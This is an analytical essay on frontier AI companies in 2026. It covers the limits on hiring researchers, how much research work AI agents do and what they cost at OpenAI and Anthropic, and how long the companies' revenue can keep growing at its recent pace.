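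Amazon also hired fast when it was already very large, growing from 798,000 employees to about 1.3 million in 2020, a factor of 1.6. But most of the new employees took warehouse and delivery jobs, which people can learn more quickly than research or most engineering. Two famous successes are also a biased sample, since they exclude companies that hired too fast and failed.

### The supply of researchers and the price of hiring them

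Ordinary engineers are eager to work at frontier AI companies. In 2026, 51 percent of coaching requests at interviewing.io, an interview-coaching company, were for interviews at Anthropic or OpenAI, according to The Pixel Pioneers' *State of the software engineering job market in 2026, part 2* (2026). Anthropic accounted for about 35 percent, twice Google's share. People who pay for coaching aren't typical applicants, and interviewing.io had only begun to offer coaching for these companies that year, but this much interest makes a shortage of candidates seem unlikely.

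Experienced AI researchers are much harder to find, because most people who have helped to train a frontier model already work for a frontier AI company. One company can hire them from another, but that adds nobody to the industry as a whole. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* found 41 publicly reported moves between frontier laboratories from January 2025 to late August 2026. Twenty-four of the moves were to Meta, 13 of them in June 2025. The count leaves out moves that were not reported, but 41 is very few compared with the thousands of people the companies hired over the same period.

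Pay is the best evidence that such people are scarce. Neuron Makers' *The Frontier · 2025*, an anonymous compilation of press reports, lists offers of more than $100 million to individual researchers, and one of about $1.5 billion that the researcher turned down. The details are hard to confirm, but companies would have little reason to make such offers if many other people could do the same work. No company could pay a large part of its staff that much.

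If Anthropic kept growing 2.7-fold a year and researchers stayed at 12 percent of the people it added, it would need about 1,100 more researchers in the year to September 2027, 2,900 the next year and 7,900 the year after. The last figure is larger than DeepMind's staff in 2025, so Anthropic could not hire most of these people from its competitors. They would have to come from universities and other fields, and learn much of the work on the job.

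Cost limits the hiring of less specialized staff more than supply does, and AI companies pay much of that cost in shares. Giving employees new shares uses no cash, but it leaves every existing shareholder with a smaller part of the company. Anthropic's operating costs in 2025 were $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. The remaining $5.3 billion equaled about $2.7 million for each person it employed that September. Average pay must have been lower, because that money also covered marketing, legal and all other costs.

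A company can afford to pay staff in shares while its value keeps rising. If Anthropic gave each additional employee $1 million in shares, the 9,000 people it would add in a year at its present growth rate would receive $9 billion, less than 1 percent of the company's $965 billion valuation in its last private funding round. Two years later, at the same growth rate, it would be adding about 66,000 people a year. If the company's value had not risen by then, their shares would cost existing shareholders nearly 7 percent of the company annually. If the share price fell, the company would have to issue even more shares to offer the same pay, and employees whose earlier grants had lost value would have less reason to stay.

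### How many newcomers a company can absorb

In *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), the economist Edith Penrose argued that even a company that can find and pay new people can grow only as fast as it can train them. Managers who have worked together know their business and one another's abilities, and a company can't buy that knowledge from outside. New managers learn it by working with the existing ones, which takes up the existing managers' time. Once the new managers have learned the business, they can help train others. Penrose's limit therefore applies only to the rate of growth, and a company could reach any size given enough time.

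The argument is easy to put into numbers. If each person who was there at the start of the year can absorb a newcomers during it, and a fraction d of the original staff leave, the company's growth factor is at most

g = 1 + a − d.

Anthropic's staff grew by a factor of 2.7 in a year, so the company had to absorb 1.7 newcomers for each existing employee, plus replacements for anyone who left. At least 63 percent of its staff in September 2026 had been there for less than a year. If it had grown steadily at that rate with no departures, half the staff would have joined within the past eight months or so. At a company that doubles every year, half the staff have joined within the past year.

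If Penrose was right, a company should tend to grow more slowly after a year of very fast growth, while it trains its new managers. Economists have found some evidence of this. In *A Closer Look at Serial Growth Rate Correlation* (2007), Alex Coad followed 10,000 French manufacturing firms and found that small ones rarely repeated a year of extreme growth. But growth at larger firms tended to persist from one year to the next, contrary to Penrose's argument. A single large order can also produce a fast year followed by a slow one, so the pattern may have nothing to do with managers.

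*Organic and Acquisitive Growth* (Lockett, Wiklund, Davidsson and Girma, 2011), a study of Swedish firms, comes closer to testing Penrose's mechanism. Firms that had grown by hiring went on to hire more slowly, while firms that had bought other companies went on to hire faster. This fits Penrose's account, because an acquired company comes with managers who already know how to work together.

OpenAI has used that method too. In March 2026 it agreed to buy the security startup Promptfoo and announced plans to acquire Astral, which makes tools for programmers, as Tetley reported. *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that it has also recruited senior managers from Google Cloud, Meta and ServiceNow. Penrose would reply that an experienced manager still has to learn how OpenAI works. Good training can shorten the time this takes, and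 OpenAI's *Arvind KC appointed Chief People Officer* includes hiring, onboarding and staff development among the duties of its new head of personnel.

Companies' actual growth is harder to reconcile with a strict limit on how fast they can absorb people. Amazon more than tripled its staff each year for three years, and Anthropic's has grown about threefold a year on average for nearly four. If there is a maximum rate, it must be higher than many managers would guess.

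A company can keep hiring after its managers run out of time to train people, but the new hires will get less done, so headcount may not show the problem. The shortage of training time is probably worst in research, where much of the knowledge is unwritten and few people have it. New salespeople take up little of senior researchers' time, so a company that hires mainly in sales can grow faster than one that hires mainly researchers.

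### Which limit comes first

The first limit on hiring research staff is a shortage of experienced people, and companies have already reached it. They have offered individual researchers more than many startups are worth, while research makes up a small share of the jobs they advertise. They could train more beginners, but that would take time from the researchers who are hardest to replace, so Penrose's limit would apply before the supply of talented graduates ran out.

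The limits on total headcount depend on the company. Money does not limit hiring at Anthropic. Its revenue grew 13-fold in the year that its staff grew 2.7-fold, and it still held more than 90 percent of the capital it had raised. The coaching figures suggest that plenty more people would have joined if offered jobs.

OpenAI is more likely to run into a financial limit. Its annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of September 2026 and had barely moved by the end of November, leaving it about 20 percent below the company's internal goal, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*. In a memo that week, its president, Greg Brockman, told staff to prepare for the scrutiny public companies face and made revenue the most important business metric. Tangermann's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Is Slashing Its Hiring Pace* had already linked Altman's January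 announcement to the company's need for money. OpenAI could protect research by cutting other jobs first, but if revenue stays flat, it will struggle to justify doubling its staff again in 2027.

Anthropic's restraint in hiring has two likely explanations. One is that its managers can't absorb new people any faster, or won't lower their standards to hire faster. If so, its growth factor should fall toward 2 or below as it passes 10,000 employees, because it will need several more layers of managers and few employees will have been there long enough to fill those jobs. The other is that Anthropic needs fewer people because its models do some of the work, the reason Altman gave for slower hiring at OpenAI.

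## AI agents doing work that new staff would have done

AI agents now do some of the research work at frontier AI companies, so headcount no longer measures all of their research labor. Agents are models that carry out a task over many steps, such as writing a program, running it and fixing the errors. In October 2026 OpenAI's researchers each ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). An agent's workday is worth far less than a person's, but agents probably add enough that research labor is growing faster than research staff.

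### Buying compute instead of hiring

A company that can't find ten more engineers, or whose managers have no time to train them, can give its existing engineers more agents and spend the money it would have paid the new hires on compute. It can keep adding labor this way for as long as it can pay for compute, so it needs more capital instead of more staff. More of that capital has to be cash, because AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, while cloud companies mostly want cash.

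Agents don't need months to learn how a company works, but they do take up employees' time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. So researchers can supervise only so many agents, just as managers in Penrose's account can train only so many newcomers. At busy times, two thirds of OpenAI's researchers now run four or more agents at once.

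### How much of the work agents finish

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) contains the best public data on what agents can do inside a frontier AI company. Among research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share that agents finished unaided rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent.

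These are estimates. OpenAI said in its September report that it used an AI classifier to sort researchers' sessions with agents by how long a person would have needed and whether the agent had succeeded. It left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. The data also cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and OpenAI warns that changes in what they delegate may explain part of the improvement. The success rate would rise even with no improvement in the models if researchers have learned which tasks agents are good at. But if they have started to hand over harder work, the models have improved more than the success rate indicates.

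Success varies a lot by type of work. Agents finished 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35 percent that involved launching one and 25 percent that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives rates of 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure.

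A 46 percent success rate doesn't mean that agents do 46 percent of a researcher's job. Handing over a three-hour task saves a researcher 0.46 × 3, or about 1.4 hours on average, minus the time spent writing instructions and checking the result. At a 25 percent success rate, the saving is only 45 minutes, which careful checking could easily use up.

In an OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. This is the most direct evidence that agents can take the place of a new employee, though the sample is tiny and the choice was hypothetical. A larger OpenAI survey, of 101 staff according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), asked what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their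 team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 percent of its compute.

The headcount answer gives a rough estimate of how much labor the agents add. If a team's output is proportional to its size, and losing its agents would reduce output as much as losing 40 percent of its people, then agents multiply output per person by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. This is probably too high, because a team that lost 40 percent of its people would drop its least useful work first. Even at 1.7, a full agent-workday is worth only about a tenth of a person's.

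Research staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have probably been growing by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8 a year. If agents added almost nothing a year ago and now multiply each person's output by 1.7, research labor grew by a factor of 2.2 to 3 over that year, and counting only people would miss much of that growth.

### What agents cost compared with a researcher

OpenAI values its researchers' use of agents at list prices, the prices outside customers pay. The March figure below comes from the investor Tomasz Tunguz, the August figures from OpenAI, and the rest from TechRadar. The annual amounts are the daily ones multiplied by 365, since agents can work on weekends.

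| 2026 | Median researcher, per day | Per year | 90th percentile, per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | $14 | $5,000 | | |
| Mid-August | over $600 | $220,000 | over $7,000 | $2.6 million |
| September | $1,500 | $550,000 | $11,000 | $4.0 million |
| October | $2,400 | $880,000 | $23,000 | $8.4 million |

OpenAI doesn't publish what it pays researchers. If a researcher costs the company $1 million a year in salary and shares, the median researcher's agents now cost nearly as much as the researcher does. The agents would cost $600,000 if only 250 working days are counted. At the 90th percentile, one person's agents cost as much as eight researchers.

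The median understates what the company spends per person because the heaviest users spend far more than the rest. A tenth of the researchers use at least $23,000 a day and another 40 percent use at least $2,400. Even if the other half used nothing, the average would be about $3,300 a day (0.1 × 23,000 + 0.4 × 2,400), or $1.2 million a year. A research organization of 1,000 people would then use at least $1.2 billion of agents a year, which is small compared with OpenAI's operating loss of $10.9 billion in a single quarter.

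OpenAI's own cost is lower than this, because list prices normally include a profit margin. But when compute is scarce, chips that run agents for researchers can't serve paying customers, and the lost revenue may be close to the list price.

Agents look much cheaper when the comparison is task by task. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, estimates that frontier models cost about 3 percent as much as a person on the longest tasks they can complete in half of their attempts. If that held at OpenAI, $880,000 would pay for attempts at the work of about 29 researchers who each cost $1 million, and half of the attempts would succeed. OpenAI's surveys show no gain anywhere near that large. The most likely explanation is that researchers use agents for a lot of work they would never have paid a person to do.

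### Why the spending can't keep doubling every month

In October, Epoch AI found that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers had recently been doubling about every month (*Data Insights*). It fitted the data with trend lines that can change slope partway through, so this rate describes only the most recent period. Growth in median spending has already slowed to 62 percent between September and October, or a doubling about every six weeks, although spending at the 90th percentile still more than doubled.

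If the median researcher's AI use doubled every month for a year, it would grow 4,096-fold, reaching $9.8 million a day by October 2027, or $3.6 billion a year. A thousand such researchers would use AI worth about 3 percent of world economic output.

The company would run out of compute long before that. Anthropic's spending on compute in the third quarter of 2026 came to nearly $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If 1,000 researchers started at $1.2 billion a year and doubled their use every month, they would reach $40 billion in

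T = ln(40/1.2) / ln(2) ≈ 5.1 months.

After about seven months at the slower October rate, agents for researchers would be using as much compute as all of Anthropic does now, leaving none for customers or for training new models.

Spending on agents has been able to grow this fast because it started from almost nothing. Once it is a large part of the budget, it can't grow much faster than the budget, and Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. The amount of work agents do can grow somewhat faster than that, because chips and software are getting better at running them. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, equivalent to doubling every five and a half months, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. That growth depends on companies continuing to buy chips at the current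 pace, so agents can relieve a shortage of staff but not a shortage of money or hardware.

### Measures that prove little

Anthropic's figures suggest that AI has increased its output of code much more than it has sped up its research. The company's leaders estimate that Claude writes more than 90 percent of its code, counting scripts and experiments, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. In the second quarter of 2026, its developers each produced eight times as much code as they had before coding agents, which Anthropic calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that the company's Mythos Preview model quadrupled their output, and Anthropic thinks the true figure is a bit lower. In August the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster,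 but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

Bad code is probably not the main reason for the gap. Anthropic's staff judged Claude's code to be about as good as human code by June 2026, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports. A better explanation is that coding is only part of research. If it takes up a share f of the work and agents make it k times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

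1 / (1 − f + f/k).

If coding is half the work and becomes eight times faster, the overall speedup is 1/(0.5 + 0.0625), or about 1.8. Even infinitely fast coding would only double the pace. OpenAI expects the same effect in its own research, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up a growing share of researchers' time.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out that measures of speed can overstate the value of AI because people take on extra tasks that weren't worth doing before. For example, a researcher who has an agent draw twenty charts instead of two has not learned ten times as much. Experiment counts can also overstate it. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but they also had much more compute to run them on.

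Revenue per employee is even less informative about research. Anthropic's rose from about $1.4 million in the year to September 2025 to $6.6 million in the year to September 2026, based on the revenue and staff numbers in its prospectus. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's at $5.1 million, based on the company's annual report. Most of Anthropic's new revenue came from customers using more of the models. Serving them takes more chips but few extra people, so the ratio would have risen even if no one at Anthropic had used an agent.

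### Replacing staff or making them more valuable

Agents might let a company do the same work with fewer people. Altman gave this reason for slowing OpenAI's hiring in January. It is most plausible for jobs with a fixed amount of work. If customers send 10,000 questions a day and agents let each support worker answer twice as many, the company needs half as many workers. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that its coding agent and ChatGPT together produced 32 times as much text for the median user in its customer support department in June 2026 as in November 2025.

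There is no fixed amount of research to do. If a researcher with agents gets 1.7 times as much done, hiring another is worth more than before, and a company with money to spend should want more researchers. At OpenAI, the combined output of the coding agent and ChatGPT grew fastest in the research department, rising 56-fold over the same months, yet the company kept adding researchers in at least some areas. The time its staff spent on safety and alignment rose 77 percent between January and September, partly because of new hires.

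Agents have already taken over some tasks at OpenAI without eliminating the jobs of the people who did them. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers took their problems to agents. One team stopped holding sessions, and its members went on to improve other systems.

The second reading fits research better for now, because agents still depend on people for most of the important ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them described working out ideas together with the company's coding agent. One researcher had no confidence that the human advantage would last. If it disappears, hiring another researcher might be worth less than spending the same money on compute.

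Staff counts don't yet show whether agents are doing work that new staff would have done. Anthropic's headcount grew almost as fast in the year to September 2026 as in the years before, which suggests that agents haven't replaced many of its workers. But its revenue grew so fast that it might have hired far more people without agents. The surge in agent use is also very recent. At OpenAI, agents' total running time passed researchers' total working time only in June, so managers planned most of the hiring in these figures before then.

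In 2027, pay may be a better guide than headcount to whether agents are doing work that new staff would have done. If Anthropic hires more slowly because its managers can't absorb newcomers any faster, it should still be willing to pay experienced researchers a great deal. If agents are taking over those researchers' work, its offers should shrink.

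## How long revenue can keep tripling

Anthropic pays for most of its staff and compute, including the agents its researchers use, with money from customers. Between the start of 2024 and August 2026, the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 50-fold, from $2.1 billion to $105 billion. Since then, growth at both companies has slowed and is now closer to doubling than tripling each year. A new kind of product could speed it up again, as coding agents did in early 2026. But if revenue tripled every year for another three years or so, it would be too large to come from making office workers somewhat more productive, and AI would have to do much of their work itself.

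### The record since 2024

The table gives annualized revenue in billions of dollars. The combined totals up to August 2026 come from You and Bye. The last row adds Anthropic's run rate for October 31 to OpenAI's, which barely changed between the end of September and the end of November.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | 2 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Start of 2025 | 5.5 | 1 | 6.5 |
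| Start of 2026 | 20 to 21 | 9 | 30 |
| August 2026 | over 40 | 65 | 105 |
| End of October 2026 | about 50 | 81 | 131 |

Combined revenue grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.6-fold in 2025. In the first seven or eight months of 2026 it grew 3.5-fold, a rate of about 7.5-fold a year. Most of the acceleration came early in the year, with the total nearly doubling in the first quarter and then taking about four months to double again.

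Anthropic's run rate rose from $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion at the end of October. At that pace, it would multiply by 2.4 in a year.

The company's recorded revenue shows the same slowdown a little later. The figures for 2026 come from Sacra's *Anthropic* (2026), a profile by a firm that tracks startups' finances. For 2025, the second-quarter figure comes from Fortune (2026) and the third-quarter figure from ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026). The first- and fourth-quarter figures were calculated by subtraction.

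| Quarter | Revenue | Growth factor over previous quarter | Growth factor over a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.38 billion | | |
| Q2 2025 | $0.79 billion | 2.1 | |
| Q3 2025 | $1.38 billion | 1.8 | |
| Q4 2025 | $2.04 billion | 1.5 | |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | 2.3 | 13 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | 2.4 | 15 |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | 1.5 | 12 |

Revenue for the whole of 2025 was about $4.6 billion, 12 times as much as in 2024, which puts 2024 at roughly $380 million.

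To triple in a year, revenue has to grow 32 percent a quarter. Anthropic's grew 47 percent in the third quarter of 2026, well above that pace even though the quarter was disappointing. But recorded revenue lags behind the run rate, so the run rate's 25 percent rise between July and October is a better guide to what comes next. Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) reports that people close to Anthropic expected its run rate to reach $100 billion by the end of the year. That would require 23 percent growth in two months, which is faster than tripling in a year.

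thezvi thought growth had slowed because Anthropic's models had fallen behind OpenAI's in practical use, and expected it to recover after the release of Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic estimated that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, growth would have been 52 percent instead of 47.

A shortage of chips may also explain some of Anthropic's slowdown. Anthropic says in its prospectus that customers want more computing than it can supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

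Growth had also slowed to about the same rate in the last quarter of 2025, but revenue then more than doubled in each of the next two quarters.

### Whose revenue is larger

Anthropic's revenue includes the fees that cloud companies keep when they sell its models, but OpenAI's does not. Anthropic argues that it is the "principal" in these sales because it sets the price and delivers the service (Business Standard, *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners*, 2026). OpenAI has told investors that this method inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars.

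In 2025 the difference was small. Anthropic sold $2.16 billion through cloud marketplaces, 47 percent of its revenue, and paid about $351 million in fees on those sales, or 16 cents per dollar. Subtracting the fees would have lowered its revenue by less than 8 percent.

The difference has since grown. Anthropic's fees to sales partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). That is about 35 cents per dollar of cloud sales, so either the cloud companies now charge much more or other partners received a good part of the money. Subtracting the $2.7 billion would lower Anthropic's revenue for those six months by about 17 percent.

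If the same proportion held in October, Anthropic's run rate would be about $67 billion by OpenAI's method, compared with OpenAI's $50 billion. By Anthropic's method, OpenAI's run rate was nearly $70 billion in September, compared with Anthropic's $81 billion in October. Anthropic is ahead by about a third using OpenAI's method and by about a sixth using its own.

Subtracting partners' fees from revenue makes little difference to the growth rate, though. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it was a year earlier, and would have been 12 or 13 times with those fees subtracted.

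### How rare such growth is

Mauboussin and Callahan (2026), in *Bayes and Base Rates*, compared OpenAI's revenue projections with the five-year sales growth of US public companies between 1950 and 2024. Companies that started with sales of $2 billion to $5 billion, in 2024 dollars, grew by an average of 7 percent a year. OpenAI projected that its revenue would rise from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $145 billion in 2029, or 108 percent a year. None of the almost 18,900 five-year periods matched that rate.

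OpenAI also projected $200 billion in revenue for 2030, which would take growth of 73 percent a year from about $13 billion in 2025. No company that began with at least $6.5 billion in sales had grown that fast for five years either. Tripling every year would require growth of 200 percent a year.

The sample is smaller than it looks, because the periods overlap and come from only 2,229 companies. An outcome that is absent from N cases is still possible, and one common rule puts its chance at 1/(N + 2). That gives 0.005 percent if each period counts as a case and 0.045 percent if each company does. Mauboussin and Callahan treat such a number as a starting point and revise it as the company reports its results.

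Anthropic's results have greatly changed the outlook. Its 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion put it in the same size group. Growing 108 percent a year for five years, which no company had achieved, would bring its revenue to about $179 billion in 2030. Its run rate is already $81 billion, so it could reach that level by growing about 25 percent a year from here.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* (2025) found three companies that had more than doubled their revenue in a single year from a base above $10 billion, but none came close to tripling it. Nvidia more than doubled its revenue two years in a row, starting from about $28 billion. The drugmaker Gilead did it in 2014 with a new hepatitis C treatment, and the gas exporter Cheniere did it in 2022, when gas prices spiked. Gilead's and Cheniere's revenues stopped growing and then fell over the next two years. The search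 relied largely on AI chatbots with spot checks, so it may have missed some cases.

OpenAI is about to join this list, since its quarterly figures and run rate suggest at least $30 billion of revenue in 2026. Anthropic's 2026 revenue will be at least $50 billion if its fourth quarter is no worse than its third. Doubling that in 2027 would roughly match Nvidia's second year of rapid growth, and tripling it would have no precedent on the list.

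The historical sample already includes many disruptive technologies, as Morgan Stanley points out in a summary of a follow-up to the base-rate study, so a technology's newness is a weak reason to expect an exception. Most of the companies with the fastest sales growth achieved it by buying other companies, so growth this fast from a company's own products is even rarer than the totals indicate.

### One adoption curve after another

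New products often spread along an S-curve. Sales multiply at a steady rate while the product is new, then slow as it runs out of people who might want it. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, a product that starts by growing g-fold a year and has reached a share s of its final sales is growing at a yearly pace of

g^(1 − s).

A product whose sales triple every year at first is still growing 2.7-fold a year when it reaches a tenth of its final sales, but only 1.7-fold at half and 1.1-fold at nine tenths. Sales can therefore go from a tenth to half of their final level in two years, and growth looks strong for most of that time.

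You and Bye suggest that AI revenue may consist of several such curves, each starting when models became good enough for a new use. OpenAI earned $28 million in 2022 and passed $1 billion in annualized revenue in 2023 as ChatGPT spread. Its growth slowed to tripling in 2024. Coding agents started another curve around the end of 2025. Anthropic (2026) announced in February that the annualized revenue of its coding agent, Claude Code, had more than doubled since the start of the year to over $2.5 billion.

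For total revenue to keep tripling, each new product has to add more revenue than the last. If coding agents level off at $100 billion a year, the next product must add $200 billion within about a year, and the one after that $600 billion. You and Bye mention large projects and general office automation as possible next steps. Both are far larger markets than chatbots or coding, but nobody knows whether models will be good enough for them in time.

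*Anthropic's S-1* (OnlyCFO, 2026) reports from the company's prospectus that models released in the previous six months produced over 80 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. This is some evidence that new models bring in new revenue, but it is weaker than it seems because customers also move their existing work to the latest model. It is better evidence of how much revenue Anthropic would lose if it stopped releasing competitive models.

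Spending by existing customers is more informative. Those that were already buying from Anthropic a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. Many have presumably found new uses for the models, since few could have needed nine times as much for their existing uses.

Revenue can't triple many more times. The 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026 paid Anthropic $26.1 billion, an average of about $2.2 million. Another ninefold increase from the same customers, or two more triplings, would bring the average to $20 million and the total to $235 billion. Customers that could pay a couple of million dollars from a software budget would probably have to take $20 million out of wages, and they would want proof that the models were worth it. OnlyCFO doubts that most of them have seen faster growth or lower costs so far.

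### How much there is to sell

In 2025, a commenter on the extrapolation to 2033 estimated that a single AI company's revenue had a soft limit of about $100 billion a year unless models improved significantly. Five million programmers, lawyers and similar professionals paying $20,000 a year each would bring in $100 billion a year. An OpenAI investor had calculated that two billion ChatGPT users worth $5 a month each would bring in $120 billion a year. The commenter expected such markets to visibly fill up between 2026 and 2028, at least for a company growing tenfold a year.

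Neither company has reached $100 billion alone, but Anthropic has come close much sooner than the estimate might have suggested. Its growth slowed as its run rate passed $65 billion, as the commenter predicted. But the limit assumed that models wouldn't improve much, and they have improved a great deal, so the slowdown can't confirm the limit.

The assumption of $20,000 per professional is the most outdated. The agents that OpenAI's median researcher uses would cost about $880,000 a year at list prices, 44 times as much. OpenAI doesn't pay those prices and few employers would, but a company can sell a professional far more use of an agent that works all night than of an assistant that answers questions.

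The estimate for ChatGPT's free users has held up better. OpenAI's advertising business reached $3 billion in annualized revenue in its first year, according to Hindustan Times. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so that is about $3 per user a year, compared with the $60 in the investor's calculation.

Epoch AI made a broader estimate in 2025. It assumed that people could do about 20 percent of the world's work, measured by value, remotely on a computer. If AI made that work 10 percent more productive and OpenAI captured a tenth of the gain, its revenue would be

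$110 trillion × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = $220 billion.

Epoch AI called these numbers speculative, and the answer is proportional to each of them. The answer depends most on what AI can do. If AI did all of this work instead of making it 10 percent more productive, the same one-tenth share would be $2.2 trillion. The table shows how long combined revenue would take to grow from $131 billion at the end of October 2026 to each amount.

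| Annual revenue | What it represents | Years if tripling | Years if doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| $220 billion | A tenth of the gain from 10 percent more productive remote work | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| $2.2 trillion | A tenth of the value of all remote work | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| $118 trillion | Current world output | 6.2 | 9.8 |

Combined revenue would therefore pass the first estimate by the summer of 2027 at either rate. For revenue to keep tripling beyond mid-2029, AI companies would have to capture more than a tenth of the value of all the work people do remotely, or also sell products for physical work.

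The last row updates You and Bye's calculation that revenue would take about six years to equal world output. The trend becomes hard to believe when followed year by year. If revenue tripled annually from $105 billion in August 2026, it would reach $315 billion in 2027, $945 billion in 2028, $2.8 trillion in 2029 and $8.5 trillion in 2030. It would pass world output, at $118 trillion, in early 2033.

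Tripling would become difficult well before then. You and Bye note that in less than four years, revenue would match the amount by which the world economy now grows in a year. After that, it could keep tripling only if the economy grew much faster or customers paid for AI with money they now spend on other things, such as wages.

But world output is a rough ceiling, because it counts only the value that each business adds, while a company's revenue also includes what it pays its suppliers. A law firm that replaces $1 million of salaries with $1 million of AI gives an AI company more revenue without producing anything more. So the calculation can't show when growth will stop, or how much richer the world would be if it didn't. It does show that anyone who forecasts revenue tripling every year until 2033 is also forecasting that AI will transform the economy by about 2030, and has to defend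 that forecast too.

### Prices, rivals and large customers

Revenue could also stall even as people use more AI, because prices are falling. A typical task costs about 40 percent less on Anthropic's Opus 5.5 than on the previous version, because the price is lower and the model is more efficient. Customers must therefore run 1.7 times as many tasks for revenue to stay level, and five times as many for it to triple. Lower prices can create that demand by making more tasks worth giving to AI. But Anthropic would need enough computing power to run them, and Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the past year.

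Competition makes it hard for AI companies to stop cutting prices. OpenAI has cut prices aggressively to win over developers, and many companies buy from both OpenAI and Anthropic and move their work to whichever has the better model, according to Sacra. Chinese developers publish models that anyone can run and adapt. The coding company Cursor built one of its models on a Chinese model, which makes it less dependent on Claude.

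Anthropic's growth also depended on a few large customers for a time. Two customers each provided 12 percent of its revenue in 2025. The five largest provided 36 percent in the first quarter of 2026 but only 21 percent in the third, according to The Indian Express (2026). Their spending doubled between those quarters, from about $1.7 billion to $3.6 billion, while spending by all other customers more than quadrupled. Without the top five, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would have been about $13.4 billion, more than its total revenue in the second quarter.

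The larger risk is that most customers can cut their spending whenever they like. About 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from usage fees. At the end of September, customers had contracts for $13.8 billion of future purchases, less than the company's revenue in the previous three months. A downturn could reach Anthropic within weeks, while a software company with yearly subscriptions would have some warning.

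Anthropic risks driving customers away by competing with them. The legal software company Spellbook moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a rival product for lawyers.

### What OpenAI's two flat months prove

OpenAI's revenue grew at a steady rate until the end of September 2026. Annualized revenue rose from $2 billion at the end of 2023 to $13 billion in August 2025, a growth factor of 3.2 per year, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025). Extending that trend gives $20 billion for the start of 2026 (the reported figure was $20 billion), $42 billion for August (a little over $40 billion reported) and $48 billion for the end of September (almost $50 billion reported).

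By the end of November the trend would have reached $58 billion, but OpenAI was still at $50 billion. The shortfall of about 14 percent is the first clear break from the trend in almost three years.

Even before it fell behind, OpenAI was planning for slower growth than it had been used to. The November figure was nearly 20 percent below its internal outlook for the fourth quarter, which implies a goal of about $62 billion. Reaching that by the end of December would have meant growing 24 percent in a quarter, a rate of 2.4-fold a year.

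People familiar with the matter blamed the latest model, GPT-6.2, which customers liked less than GPT-6. Sales had surged after GPT-6 came out in September, so some customers may have just increased their spending earlier. From August to the end of November as a whole, revenue grew at an annual pace of about 2.1-fold. But consumers and businesses both spent less than OpenAI had expected, and a problem with one product would not usually affect both.

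Two flat months are weak evidence about a trend measured in years. OpenAI's run rate has usually become public only every few months, so earlier flat spells could have passed unnoticed. Suppose that a company whose revenue is still tripling, in bursts after each successful model, has two flat months 20 percent of the time, and that a company whose market is filling up has them 50 percent of the time. By Bayes' theorem, the stall then multiplies the odds of the second explanation over the first by 2.5. Someone who started at even odds should now put the chance that OpenAI's market is filling up at about 71 percent. Both frequencies are guesses, but only much more extreme ones would settle the question.

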